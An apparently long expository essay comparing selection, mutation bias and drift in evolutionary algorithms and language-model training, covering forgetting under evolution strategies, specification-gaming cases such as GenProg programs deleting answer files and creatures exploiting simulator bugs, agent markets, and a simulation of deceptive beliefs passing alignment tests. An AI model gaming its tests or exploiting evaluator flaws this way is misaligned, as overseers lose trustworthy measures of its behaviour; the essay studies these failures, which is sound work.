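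Abilities outside the four tasks improved in some cases and declined in others. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the Qwen model's score went from 77.5% to 73.8% under the evolution strategy and to 78.3% under GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, its score rose from 79.7% to 81.9% under the evolution strategy and fell to 78.4% under GRPO. The evolution strategy also raised the chemistry score by more than five points before chemistry training began.

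To see whether the lost abilities were due to chance, the researchers moved the original model's weights in a straight line, either in the direction the evolution strategy had taken or in random directions. Over the same distance, both reduced performance on MMLU and IFEval by similar amounts. This is the closest these studies come to a neutral control. A fuller control would run the whole procedure with the scores shuffled among the copies.

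Ba and colleagues disagree that the large movement causes forgetting. Their evolution strategy moved four models' weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but undoing the smallest weight changes, which made up most of the total number, had little effect on the trained task. Other abilities largely survived. After training on school mathematics, three models' average single-try accuracy on five other tasks changed by about +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 percentage points. Ba and colleagues suggest that Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted, or adapted too closely to its small training set.

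Abdi and colleagues did use only 200 training examples and a single test of earlier abilities. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* also used 200 examples per task but found no overfitting on the trained tasks even after 300 rounds, which counts somewhat against that explanation. Both sides could be partly right if a model keeps its abilities until random changes have moved its weights a certain distance, and then starts to lose them. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) builds on a similar idea from 2024, that a model stays safe within a "basin" around its original weights and becomes unsafe outside it. On that view, a short run could do little harm and a longer one with the same settings could do a lot.

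### Forgetting when the movement has a direction

Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the error, then changes it that way. In the unit with 100 inputs, it raises the total by raising every weight. If each weight rises by 0.01, the total rises by 1.0 in one step because none of the changes cancel out. Random noise of the same size took 100 generations to produce a shift that large.

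How far a network's weights have moved is a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, the evolution strategy moved the Qwen model's weights about 90 times as far as GRPO did, but over equal distances, moving in GRPO's direction lowered MMLU and IFEval scores more. GRPO still preserved those abilities better overall because it stopped after a very short distance.

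Directed changes can also affect behaviour outside the task. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained small add-ons to the weights of 18 language models by gradient descent. They then replaced each add-on's effect with its average, so that every input received the same change. This kept 85% of the improvement on 17 tasks. Such a change would also act on inputs unrelated to the task, much as selecting for a higher walking total shifts the robot's response at a ledge.

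*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes the loss of stored facts to this kind of overlap. A fact is at risk if the model represents it similarly to the new material. Penalizing the size of weight changes barely reduced forgetting, because the penalty restrained all changes regardless of which facts overlapped.

Gradient training can suppress a behaviour without erasing the information behind it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a small movement of the weights removed the behaviour, but the information was still detectable inside the network and faded slowly as the weights drifted. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls every weight towards zero, made the information disappear sooner. Like a biased mutation operator, it moves the weights steadily in one direction whether or not the task requires it.

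Forgetting also depends on the type of gradient training. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) reports that, in recent comparisons, models tended to forget less after reinforcement learning on their own answers than after supervised fine-tuning, which trains them to imitate supplied examples. GRPO trains a model on its own answers, so comparing evolution strategies with it is a demanding test. Models also tend to forget more the further their answers shift from those of the original model.

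Gradient training and evolution strategies also differ in when they do damage. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) argues that gradient updates are most likely to do damage early, when the model's errors are large, and reduces forgetting by adjusting the step size to the error. An evolution strategy standardises its scores in every round, so its random steps stay about the same size however well the model is doing. Stopping soon after the score levels off would avoid some of the drift that Abdi and colleagues observed.

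The most direct way to protect an earlier ability is to make it part of the training objective again. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that mixing some of the original training data into the new data significantly reduced forgetting. For the robot, the equivalent is to put a few ledges on the test ground. Outside developers can rarely do this with a language model, because the companies behind most current models have not released all the original data.

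## When evolved agents departed from their purpose, was drift the cause?

Most documented cases of evolved agents going wrong come from Lehman and colleagues, who collected accounts from the researchers who ran the experiments. The accounts mention no neutral controls, so we have to infer the cause from other evidence. The most useful evidence is what happened when the researchers changed how they scored the agents. If the odd behaviour disappeared once it no longer raised the score, selection had been maintaining it. A change caused by genetic drift or mutation bias would probably have persisted, because neither depends on the score.

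### Creatures scored on speed and height

Karl Sims's virtual creatures were made of jointed blocks, with a small network driving the joints. The algorithm evolved the body and the network at the same time. A typical run had 300 creatures and lasted 50 to 100 generations, with the best fifth surviving each generation.

Geometry helps explain why scoring these creatures on average ground speed produced tall ones that fell over. If a rigid tower tips over without sliding, its centre lands half its height away from its base. The centre of a 2-metre tower moves 1 metre, which averages 0.1 metres per second over a ten-second trial, and a 4-metre tower averages 0.2. Each mutation that makes the creature a little taller raises its score. Walking is harder to evolve through small changes, because several limbs have to work together before the creature gets anywhere.

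To stop creatures from scoring by falling over, Sims switched off each one's muscles and the friction before its trial, until its centre of mass stopped sinking. His land creatures then evolved to crawl, hop and shuffle instead. This is good evidence that selection had caused the falling.

Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, using a different simulator. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but sometimes it produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, so towers could no longer score well by standing still.

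Some of the new creatures were extremely tall, and according to their scores they jumped nearly ten times as high as before. When Krcah watched them, he saw long poles with a few large blocks at the top. A creature would kick the foot of its pole off the ground and fall head first, swinging the foot high into the air. Because the foot had started lowest, this counted as a jump under the formula.

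Sims's score for jumping would have given this trick very little, because he measured the height of whichever part was lowest. A creature standing on its head would score zero. But his collision code contained an error, and creatures that struck two corners of their own bodies together in a certain way shot into the air. Krcah's simulator worked and the fault was in his formula, whereas Sims's fault was in the simulator. Selection favoured the wrong behaviour in both cases because the algorithm received only the final score.

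### Programs that passed their tests

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving variants of it. The user supplies a set of tests, and a variant's fitness is the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. The tests didn't check that the output contained the numbers from the input, a requirement that a human programmer would take for granted.

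In another project, the score limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program uses no processor time, so it never reaches the limit.

A third case looks similar but has a different explanation. Researchers scored each program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although all of them were still broken. One variant had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the scoring code gave a perfect score when it found nothing to compare.

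Selection can't have spread the deletion through the population in the usual way, because the variant that deleted the files scored no higher than the other programs, which also got full marks. A single chance mutation was enough to cause the deletion. After that, as long as every program had the same score, the algorithm was in effect choosing parents at random. If nobody had noticed, genetic drift and mutation bias could have changed the programs in any direction while the scores stayed perfect.

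### Patterns in the test

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve networks that could learn new things without forgetting old ones. Each simulated agent encountered a series of objects several times and was rewarded for eating food and punished for eating poison. The researchers randomly changed which objects were edible each generation, so that agents would have to learn this during their lives instead of inheriting it.

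Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input, so they couldn't have been recognising the objects. The researchers then found that their program had always alternated food and poison. An agent could do well by eating after poison and refusing after food. Once the researchers put the objects in random order, this strategy stopped working.

Agents probably scored higher by alternating than they would have by learning which objects were poisonous. Suppose there are six objects, three of them poisonous. A learner with no other information has to guess the first time it meets each object, and gets about three of the six guesses wrong. An agent that alternates makes at most one mistake, on the first object. Selection would therefore have favoured alternation even in a population of good learners.

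Alternation is also much simpler than a working memory for six objects, so random mutations should produce it more often. This bias in the introduction of variants makes an exploit likely to appear before the intended solution. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task, which suggests that selection and this bias often act together.

### Errors in the simulator

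Robert Feldt ran into such a loophole in 1997, when he was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. A good score required low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

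He couldn't find an error in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The controllers were applying a force too large for the computer to store. In a number format with 16 binary digits, for example, the largest value is 65,535, and adding 1 to it gives 0. A similar overflow sometimes made the simulator record the huge force as zero, and therefore as causing no stress, when it would have torn a real aircraft apart. The speed of the result suggests that many untrained controllers already caused the overflow, so little evolution was needed beyond copying them.

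Researchers often call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the reality gap. It matters more in evolution than in ordinary engineering because selection favours designs that benefit from the simulator's mistakes. A small simulator error that affects one random design in a thousand may affect every design after 50 generations.

Sims's swimming creatures are an example. His simulator calculated motion in short time steps, and its first version used a simple method that became inaccurate when parts moved quickly. The errors hardly mattered for ordinary swimming, but creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts gained energy from them and moved through the water at impossible speeds.

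Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with simulated soft robots. To save computation, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved with so few cells, and therefore such long time steps, that their lower edges could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed them out again, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate across the floor. The researchers fixed this by setting a larger minimum size, increasing the damping on contact with the ground and changing how they calculated the time step. Selection had favoured small bodies because they gained energy from the simulator's error, though someone who had seen only that the robots were shrinking might have suspected a mutation bias.

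### Worlds without a set goal

Tierra, which Thomas Ray built in 1990, consists of small programs that copy themselves inside a computer's memory. The programs are not given a score. The system removes the oldest ones and those that cause the most errors. Copying is unreliable, so there are always mutations. Ray expected to spend years adjusting Tierra, but complex relationships evolved the first time it ran without crashing.

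Some Tierra programs evolved into parasites. A program finds its next piece of code by searching for a matching pattern, and the search can extend into a neighbouring program. A mutant that has lost its copying instructions can therefore still reproduce by running its neighbour's. Its genome is shorter, so each copy takes less time. If every instruction takes the same time to copy, a program half as long can make twice as many copies in the same period.

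Parasites can't take over completely, because they need neighbours that still have the copying code. Hosts whose patterns no longer matched escaped the parasites, and parasites with new matching patterns then spread. Other programs took processor time from the parasites and used it to copy themselves. Some programs cooperated with identical neighbours, and cheats exploited the cooperators.

Ray's first program copied itself without help, so the parasites that evolved from it behaved very differently, but they did not depart from any goal. Selection for leaving more copies explains the change well, although chance must have affected when each type appeared.

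Larry Yaeger's Polyworld puts a few hundred agents on a flat surface, where they look for food, mate, fight and eat carcasses. Each agent has a neural network that changes with experience. Its genome determines the network's wiring and the agent's size, speed, colour and mutation rate. Over long runs, cannibalism, mimicry and predator-prey relationships have appeared.

Cannibalism provides food, so selection for survival could plausibly explain it. But Yaeger gave his agents the ability to fight and eat carcasses from the start, so some cannibalism would probably occur even among agents with random genomes. Measuring how much selection added would require comparing evolved agents with agents that have random genomes.

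| Case | What earned copies | What evolved | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's walkers | Average ground speed | Towers that fell over | Selection for the score |
| Krcah's jumpers | Height of the centre of gravity, then of the block that started lowest | Motionless towers, then somersaults | Selection for each score |
| GenProg's sorting program | Tests passed | A program that returned an empty list | Selection for the score |
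| GenProg's missing files | Similarity to stored answers | Broken programs with full marks | One chance mutation, which then removed selection |
| Ellefsen's networks | Eating food and avoiding poison | Eating at every other object | Selection, probably with easy supply |
| Feldt's aircraft brake | Low stress during braking | Forces too large to store | Selection, probably with easy supply |
| Ray's Tierra | Copying itself | Parasites and cheats | Selection for more copies |
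| Yaeger's Polyworld | Surviving and mating | Cannibalism and mimicry | Probably selection, but uncertain |

Selection for the literal score explains every case in the table that had a score, except the missing files. For the walkers and the food-and-poison networks, changing the trial also removed the unwanted behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a plausible story about why the behaviour raised the score.

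Literal selection can also produce something useful. Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to collect gaits that a six-legged robot could use if it was damaged. They expected the cell for gaits in which no foot touched the ground to stay empty, but the algorithm found a legitimate way to move without feet, in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

### A circuit that distinguishes two tones

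Selection can produce exactly the behaviour the designer wanted through a very strange design. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, which is made of many small cells whose functions and connections a computer can reset at any time. He used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, where each cell could receive signals from its four neighbours. A genome of 1,800 bits specified what all 100 cells did.

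The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by producing 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the signal would have made this easy, but Thompson didn't provide one. A cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while the tones repeat every thousandth and ten-thousandth of a second. The cells therefore had to measure intervals tens of thousands of times longer than their reaction time.

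The population had 50 genomes. In each generation, the algorithm kept the best one unchanged and bred the other 49 by crossover and mutation. Mutation changed an average of 2.7 bits per genome. To test a genome, the equipment set up its circuit on the chip and played ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone in random order. The score was the absolute difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Each test took about five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

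Thompson had to adjust the scoring before it worked. An earlier version recorded only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, so circuits got no credit for partial progress, and evolution failed. The formula also gave a small score to circuits that passed the input straight to the output, because the equipment measured the two tones slightly differently. He corrected the formula to give these circuits zero. Otherwise, a population could have become stuck with them, and this might have been another case where selection followed the literal score instead of its purpose.

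The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts, and its score came from measurement noise. After 650 generations the output had begun to differ clearly between the tones. By generation 3,500 it looked perfect apart from rare spikes, which disappeared at about generation 4,100. Nothing visible changed in the last 1,000 generations.

One change along the way resembles the left-leading and right-leading robots. At generation 1,400 the output was mostly high for the low tone. By generation 2,800 it was low for the low tone and high for the high one. The score is the same whichever tone gets the high voltage, so selection for the score doesn't explain the reversal by itself. The new type could have spread by genetic drift, or because it also happened to separate the tones better. The second seems more likely because performance improved over the same period, but the published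 account doesn't show which happened.

### Why nobody could read the design

Thompson then tried to find out which parts of the circuit mattered. He forced cells to give a constant output, one after another, and left each cell that way if the circuit still worked. He ended up with 32 cells that he couldn't hold constant without harming performance. Several of these had no connection through which they could affect the output.

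Holding some of the unconnected cells at a constant value caused only occasional unwanted pulses or a short delay. Doing the same to another made the circuit perform much worse, although no other cell used its output. Thompson suggested that the cells might be affecting their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but later retellings, including the one by Lehman and colleagues, present electromagnetic coupling as established.

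Further tests explained some of this. The unconnected cells lay next to, or on, the paths of signals whose exact timing was crucial, so changing the cells probably changed that timing. The main mechanism remained unexplained. When the input went high, the whole circuit became still within about 20 billionths of a second. Yet when the input dropped again, the circuit settled on the right answer within 200 billionths of a second, as if it had timed the pulse, although nothing in it had appeared to change during that time. A simulation of the circuit didn't work, and neither did a copy built from separate components. The best guess was that some part of the chip slowly gained or lost electric charge during the pulse.

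Engineers usually avoid designs like this. They divide a system into parts, limit how the parts can affect one another, and then combine them into larger ones. This makes each part understandable on its own, but it also rules out most possible circuits. Thompson's algorithm had no such restriction, because the score measured only the output. Many different circuits would have scored equally well, and selection did not favour those a person could understand. Mutation and chance therefore strongly influenced the circuit's internal structure, even though selection determined what it did.

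The circuit may use so few cells because selection also favoured genomes that tolerate mutation. Suppose that any mutation in a working cell ruins the circuit and all other mutations are harmless. If each copy receives an average of 2.7 mutations spread evenly over 100 cells, a circuit that uses 32 of the cells receives an average of 0.86 harmful mutations per copy, and about 42% of its copies (e^(−0.86)) have none. If it used all 100 cells, only about 7% (e^(−2.7)) would have none. The smaller circuit would therefore leave about six times as many good copies for the same score. Thompson mentions this effect as a possible reason for the small core, although real mutations wouldn't all be either fatal or harmless.

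### Outside the conditions of the test

During evolution, the chip's temperature stayed between about 26 °C and 36 °C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output occasionally jumped briefly to the wrong voltage. The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended on physical properties of the chip that change with temperature.

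He also moved the circuits to a different part of the same chip. The best one lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population was within 0.1% of perfect there. After 100 more generations, the population had a perfect circuit again. When he moved this population back to the original corner, its best circuit got worse, but another one worked perfectly. The evolved circuit also performed less well on a second chip of the same model.

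These results are less extreme than the usual story, in which the circuit worked only on one chip at one temperature. The circuit also worked on tones it had never been tested on. At its normal temperature, it gave a steady 5 volts for tones above about 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for tones below about 1.6 kHz.

Evolved designs can fail elsewhere because selection doesn't remove dependence on conditions that never change during testing. The circuit tolerated 10 °C of temperature variation, the same amount that occurred during testing. The chip stayed the same, so the circuit could rely on small peculiarities of one corner of it. Selection could produce such dependence if the peculiarity improved the score, or it could arise by chance if the peculiarity made no difference. Digital organisms have also behaved differently under test than outside it.

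In the experiment on moving the circuits, the best-scoring circuit in one place was not the best in another, and nobody could have known which would transfer well without trying them. Thompson proposed testing each circuit on several chips at different temperatures, so that selection would remove the ones that needed particular conditions.

Thompson's circuit would not work in a simulator, which would leave out the physical effects it relied on. An agent evolved in a simulator can fail in the physical world for a similar reason. Sims's swimmers would fail there because they relied on effects that only a simulator would contain, although this was partly due to a bug that could be fixed.

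### Leftovers and chance

Selection for the score doesn't explain everything that evolves. One of Krcah's swimming creatures had a small, fin-like block on its back, placed so neatly that an observer would probably assume it had a purpose. Researchers traced the creature's ancestry and found that the block had been added at random early in the run and was originally large. It later got in the way of swimming, but the mutation operator could not delete body parts, so selection favoured mutations that shrank the block to the smallest allowed size and moved it to where it did least harm.

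The fin shows mutation bias and selection working together. Selection explains its size and position, but it was there because the operator could not delete parts. An operator that could remove a block would probably have removed the fin without changing the score.

Evolved computer programs also tend to accumulate useless code, a problem called bloat. In early experiments, programs kept growing until they took too long to run, although much of their code could be deleted without changing what they did. Lehman and colleagues favour the explanation that useless code protects the useful code from mutation. Suppose that each copy of a program has one mutation at a random instruction. If 20 of the program's 40 instructions are useful, half of all mutations hit a useful instruction. If useless code lengthens the program to 200 instructions, only a tenth do. Both versions score the same, but the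 longer one leaves more undamaged offspring.

Extra code protects the useful instructions only if the number of mutations per copy stays about the same as the program grows. If every instruction has its own fixed chance of mutating, extra code gives no protection. Programs would also grow if the mutation operator added more code than it removed, just as NEAT's mutations make networks grow. A neutral control could distinguish between the two explanations.

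Something similar happened in Avida when researchers let the mutation rate evolve. They had expected this to help, but the programs evolved to stop mutating altogether. Most mutations are harmful, so a program that copies itself perfectly has an advantage in the short run, even though its descendants can't improve.

A trait can also survive because it is linked to a beneficial one. In the Aevol simulation, researchers evolved organisms that released a substance that helped their neighbours, then increased the fitness penalty for producing it. Most populations soon stopped making the substance. A few kept making it, even when the researchers repeated this second stage many times from the same starting population.

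In those populations, the genes for the substance often overlapped with genes needed for metabolism, so a mutation that stopped production would usually break something essential too. Because the repeats kept giving the same result, chance during the second stage can't explain the difference. It must already have been in the genomes when that stage began, and chance in the first stage may have helped put it there.

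Chance is easiest to see when the same experiment ends differently each time. Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida to reward EQU, the operation that compares two numbers, in many separate populations. EQU evolved in only about half of them. The successful programs each performed it differently, using between 17 and 43 instructions. In two of them, an earlier mutation had cut fitness in half, and its carriers had to survive until a later mutation combined with it to complete the operation.

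Sims similarly found that creatures within one population usually became alike, but separate runs with the same score could produce completely different ways of moving. Selection made all the creatures move, and the order in which mutations happened to arise influenced how they moved. The looping robots of Watson and colleagues may be another mixed case, because looping was effective and many of the possible genomes produced it.

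So in these histories, drift mainly affects which solution a population reaches among those that would survive selection. It can determine which loophole the population finds, which leftover it carries and which of many unreadable circuits it ends up with, but that is different from causing the agent to pursue the wrong result.

### How representative are the cases?

Lehman and colleagues used mailing lists to ask researchers in the field for stories, and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. They call the result a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted how many experiments went as planned, so readers can't work out a failure rate from the collection.

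The people who ran the experiments wrote or checked the collection's accounts, and many of the cases had already appeared in scientific papers. In several cases, the researchers confirmed an explanation by changing the experiment. But the account of the electronic circuit shows that details can become more dramatic in retelling, even in a collection meant to prevent this.

Lehman and colleagues believe the most common source of surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers mean to select and what they actually select. They suggest a survey to measure how often researchers are surprised. It might show how common these mismatches are, but it would still depend on what researchers noticed.

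This matters for comparing selection with drift. People tend to notice an exploit because it produces an unusually high score, as Feldt's and Krcah's did, or looks ridiculous. Gradual change in something the score doesn't measure does neither. If a six-legged robot slowly lost its habit of stopping at ledges, its designers would have nothing striking to submit.

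## What happens when language-model agents mutate and compete?

Pilgrim and colleagues simulated two markets for language-model agents and ran a neutral control, which the older cases lacked. They also kept the evolved prompts, so we can read what changed as well as measure it.

### Two markets for arithmetic

Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds, with ten runs of each market and ten of the control. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each round, every agent received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The researchers switched off extended thinking, a mode in which the model works through a problem before it responds, so any working had to appear in the response. They measured response length in tokens, the word fragments from which a language model builds text.

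Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency, and both markets paid 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. The only charge in the accuracy market was a 500-unit fine for each wrong answer, and the only charge in the token market was 1 unit per token. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. A new agent then replaced it, using a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

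The two markets were about equally harsh at first. In the accuracy market, an agent breaks even if it is right 80% of the time. The first agents were right 37% of the time, so on average they lost 215 units a round and would go bankrupt in the fifth. In the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer. The first agents used 309, so they lost 209 units a round.

Nobody told the agents the payment rules, whether their answers were right or that they could go bankrupt, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts didn't have this information either, so the agents had no way to plan for their market.

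| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The evolved prompts are easy to interpret. Late prompts in the accuracy market included instructions to "work through each problem step by step" and to double-check calculations. Late prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". The rewriting model added both kinds of instruction, neither of which was in the original prompt, and selection kept a different kind in each market.

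The token market had not settled after 25 rounds. The average agent used 160 tokens per answer and was still losing 60 units a round, so even shorter answers would have been more profitable.

### How much of the change was selection?

Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral runs, which had no selection. If there were no real trend, a change that consistent across ten runs would turn up about 4% of the time (p = 0.039). But Pilgrim and colleagues did 12 such tests, which makes at least one false alarm more likely. A standard correction for this raises the p-value to 0.117, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

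However, ten runs can easily miss a real effect. If the neutral result is accurate, selection would account for only 27 points of the accuracy market's 57-point rise (from 67% to 94%). In the token market, selection would have lowered accuracy by 57 points (from 67% to 10%) instead of 27, because it also offset rewrites that tended to improve accuracy.

Both of these differences from the control remained significant after the correction, as did the token market's shorter answers. The accuracy market's longer answers did not (443 tokens against 383, p = 0.212), so the way the model tends to rewrite may explain them.

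The control suits the token market better than the accuracy market. It replaced agents at almost exactly the same rate as the token market, which averaged 1.99 per round, but the accuracy market replaced only 0.74. The control's neutral prompts were therefore rewritten more than the accuracy market's, so the comparison may overstate how much rewriting alone would have raised accuracy there.

None of the runs involved much rewriting. Each round replaced a tenth of the population, so the average prompt at the end of a neutral run was only two or three rewrites away from its founder. We don't know from this experiment whether accuracy without selection would have kept rising, levelled off or fallen over 100 rewrites.

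Each run began with 20 prompts, all rewrites of the same original, and a founding lineage is one of these prompts with all its descendants. In the neutral runs, chance alone removed about 13 of the 20 lineages. The token market replaced almost the same number of agents, but in eight of its ten runs only one lineage survived, which happened in none of the neutral runs. Selection explains why one lineage took over so fast, but luck probably affected which one, since its members had to receive a suitably terse rewrite before the other lineages did.

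### Correlated response

The token market's payments didn't depend on accuracy, so it could not select for wrong answers directly. Accuracy fell because shorter answers tended to be less accurate. Multiplying five-digit numbers takes many small steps, and a language model is more likely to get them right if it writes them out. Across all 1,751 agents, average token use and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 (the maximum is 1). The correlation was almost as high in the neutral runs (0.78), so selection did not create it.

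Biologists have an equation for this. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold used it in a 1983 paper on measuring selection when traits are correlated:

Δz = Gβ

Here Δz lists the change in the average of each trait over one generation. The selection gradient, β, lists how strongly selection acts on each trait directly, which means how much relative fitness rises with that trait while the others stay the same. G is a table of heritable variation. It gives the variance of each trait and the covariance of each pair, counting only differences that offspring inherit. For two traits, the equation becomes:

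change in trait 1 = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

change in trait 2 = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Suppose agents' token use and accuracy are both measured in standard deviations, so each has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. If market selection acts only on token use, with a gradient of −0.5, token use changes by 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 and accuracy by 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4. Accuracy falls because it covaries with token use, even though selection does not act on it directly.

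By the same equation, keeping accuracy constant would require the market to select for it with a gradient of 0.4, which cancels the −0.4. But that selection also raises token use by 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so token use falls by only 0.18 instead of 0.5, and nearly two-thirds of the saving is lost.

Pilgrim and colleagues suggest trying a market that prices both traits. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) describes a related rule for evolving compact symbolic notations for language models to reason in. Selection is based first on whether an answer is correct and second on how few tokens it took, so a short wrong answer can't beat a long correct one.

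The figure of 0.8 in the example is assumed, not measured. The correlation of 0.82 is between the agents' observed traits, and differences in those traits are partly due to luck. An agent may have written a long, correct answer once for reasons unrelated to its prompt, and its offspring would not inherit that. Estimating G would require comparing parents with their offspring to see, for example, whether long-winded parents have accurate offspring. The researchers recorded which agents descended from which, so their data might allow this.

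In this form, the equation also has no term for mutation bias. It assumes that offspring resemble their parents on average, so it predicts no average change without selection. If the 29-point rise in the neutral runs was real, a full account of these markets needs a second term for the average change caused by rewriting.

The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It used one model and one kind of task. One market has fines and the other has a token charge instead, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either rule. The researchers adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot. They also chose arithmetic because they already knew that working and accuracy go together. The experiment is good evidence that selection on a priced trait can also change an unpriced one, but it doesn't help predict which traits are linked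 when nobody knows in advance.

### Selection by an imperfect test

In the token market, the researchers could measure the trait that nobody paid for. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) considers a harder case, in which the evaluator can measure only a proxy for what matters.

The simulation represents each model as a set of "beliefs" instead of running a real language model. Each belief has two main numbers. One is its true value, which is positive if the belief does good in the world and negative if it does harm. The other is its signal, which is how good it looks on an alignment test, a test of whether a model behaves as its makers intend. A belief counts as deceptive if its value is negative but its signal is positive. Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score, F, is the average signal of the active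 ones.

A model's chance of being a parent is proportional to e^(bF), where F is its score and b sets the strength of selection. A model that scores 0.1 more than another leaves about 1.1 times as many copies at b = 1 and about 4.5 times as many at b = 15.

In the simplest version, there is no mutation, and values and signals follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

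1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

This share is 25% when the test has no relation to true value (ρ = 0), about 10% at ρ = 0.8 and zero at ρ = 1. With ρ = 0, selection raised the share to 35%. Selection removed beliefs with bad signals, and about half of the beliefs it kept were harmful.

Test scores ended at about 0.4 whatever their correlation (ρ) with true value, but the average true value ranged from −0.03 at ρ = 0 to 0.40 at ρ = 1. This is another case of correlated response. With variances of 1, the Lande-Arnold equation predicts that true value will change ρ times as much as the test score, so selecting for higher scores improves true value only to the extent that the two are correlated.

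In a second version, also without mutation, the beliefs came from three clusters. Benign beliefs averaged 0.7 in both value and signal. Deceptive beliefs averaged −0.7 in value and 0.7 in signal, and neutral beliefs were close to zero in both. The final ratio of deceptive beliefs was 0.318 when the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, and 0.553 when it supplied half.

Eicher calls the first of these results troubling, but its two figures measure different things. The 10% is the share of beliefs that came from one cluster, while the 0.318 counts every belief with a negative value and a positive signal, whichever cluster it came from. Many neutral beliefs would qualify because their cluster is so close to zero. If every cluster had a standard deviation of 0.5, with value and signal independent within it, and the other two clusters each supplied 45% of the beliefs, about 24%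 of all beliefs would count as deceptive before any selection. The share would then have risen by about a third, to 32%, rather than tripled.

Eicher attributes most of the change in the versions without mutation to genetic drift, which seems too broad because selection is very strong at b = 15. Stronger selection did make little difference to the final result in the simplest version, where between 19% and 21% of beliefs were deceptive at every strength, but this is probably because the algorithm could only copy existing models. Once one of the best starting models had taken over, selection could not change the population further, and a larger b only made this happen sooner. Chance has more influence on whether benign or deceptive beliefs spread in the three-cluster version, because both look equally good on the test.

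A third version added mutation, which swapped some of a copy's beliefs for random ones from the whole pool. This gave selection a steady supply of new variants, and at b = 15 the average test score rose from 0.70 to 0.96. The true value was −0.058 at b = 1 and −0.083 at b = 15, almost the same range as in the three-cluster runs without mutation (−0.048 to −0.080). Mutation therefore made the models much better at the test without improving their true value. Eicher also argues that mutation helps evolution to support deceptive beliefs, but a difference of a few hundredths is weak evidence for that.

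In the last version, the test changed during the run. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs alone lowered the true value by 0.060. Gradually improving the correlation between signal and value lowered the deceptive ratio by 0.044 but also lowered test scores. With both changes and mutation, the deceptive ratio fell by 0.087 and the true value rose by 0.122, while test scores stayed about the same.

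A simulation like this can show what follows from its assumptions. For example, if harmful and useful beliefs score the same, selecting harder on those scores won't separate them. It can't show that real models hold beliefs in clusters like these, and nobody has measured ρ for a real alignment test. The main comparisons of selection strength also start at b = 1, so they omit the neutral control of b = 0, where every model has the same chance of being copied.

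### Cooperation among language-model agents

The experiment closest to the simulated markets is an older one, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024). In it, 12 agents played a game in which a donor gives away some of its resources and the recipient gets double that amount. Everyone ends up richer if everyone gives, but an agent that keeps its resources does better in the short run. After 12 rounds, the richest half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own strategies. This process continued for ten generations.

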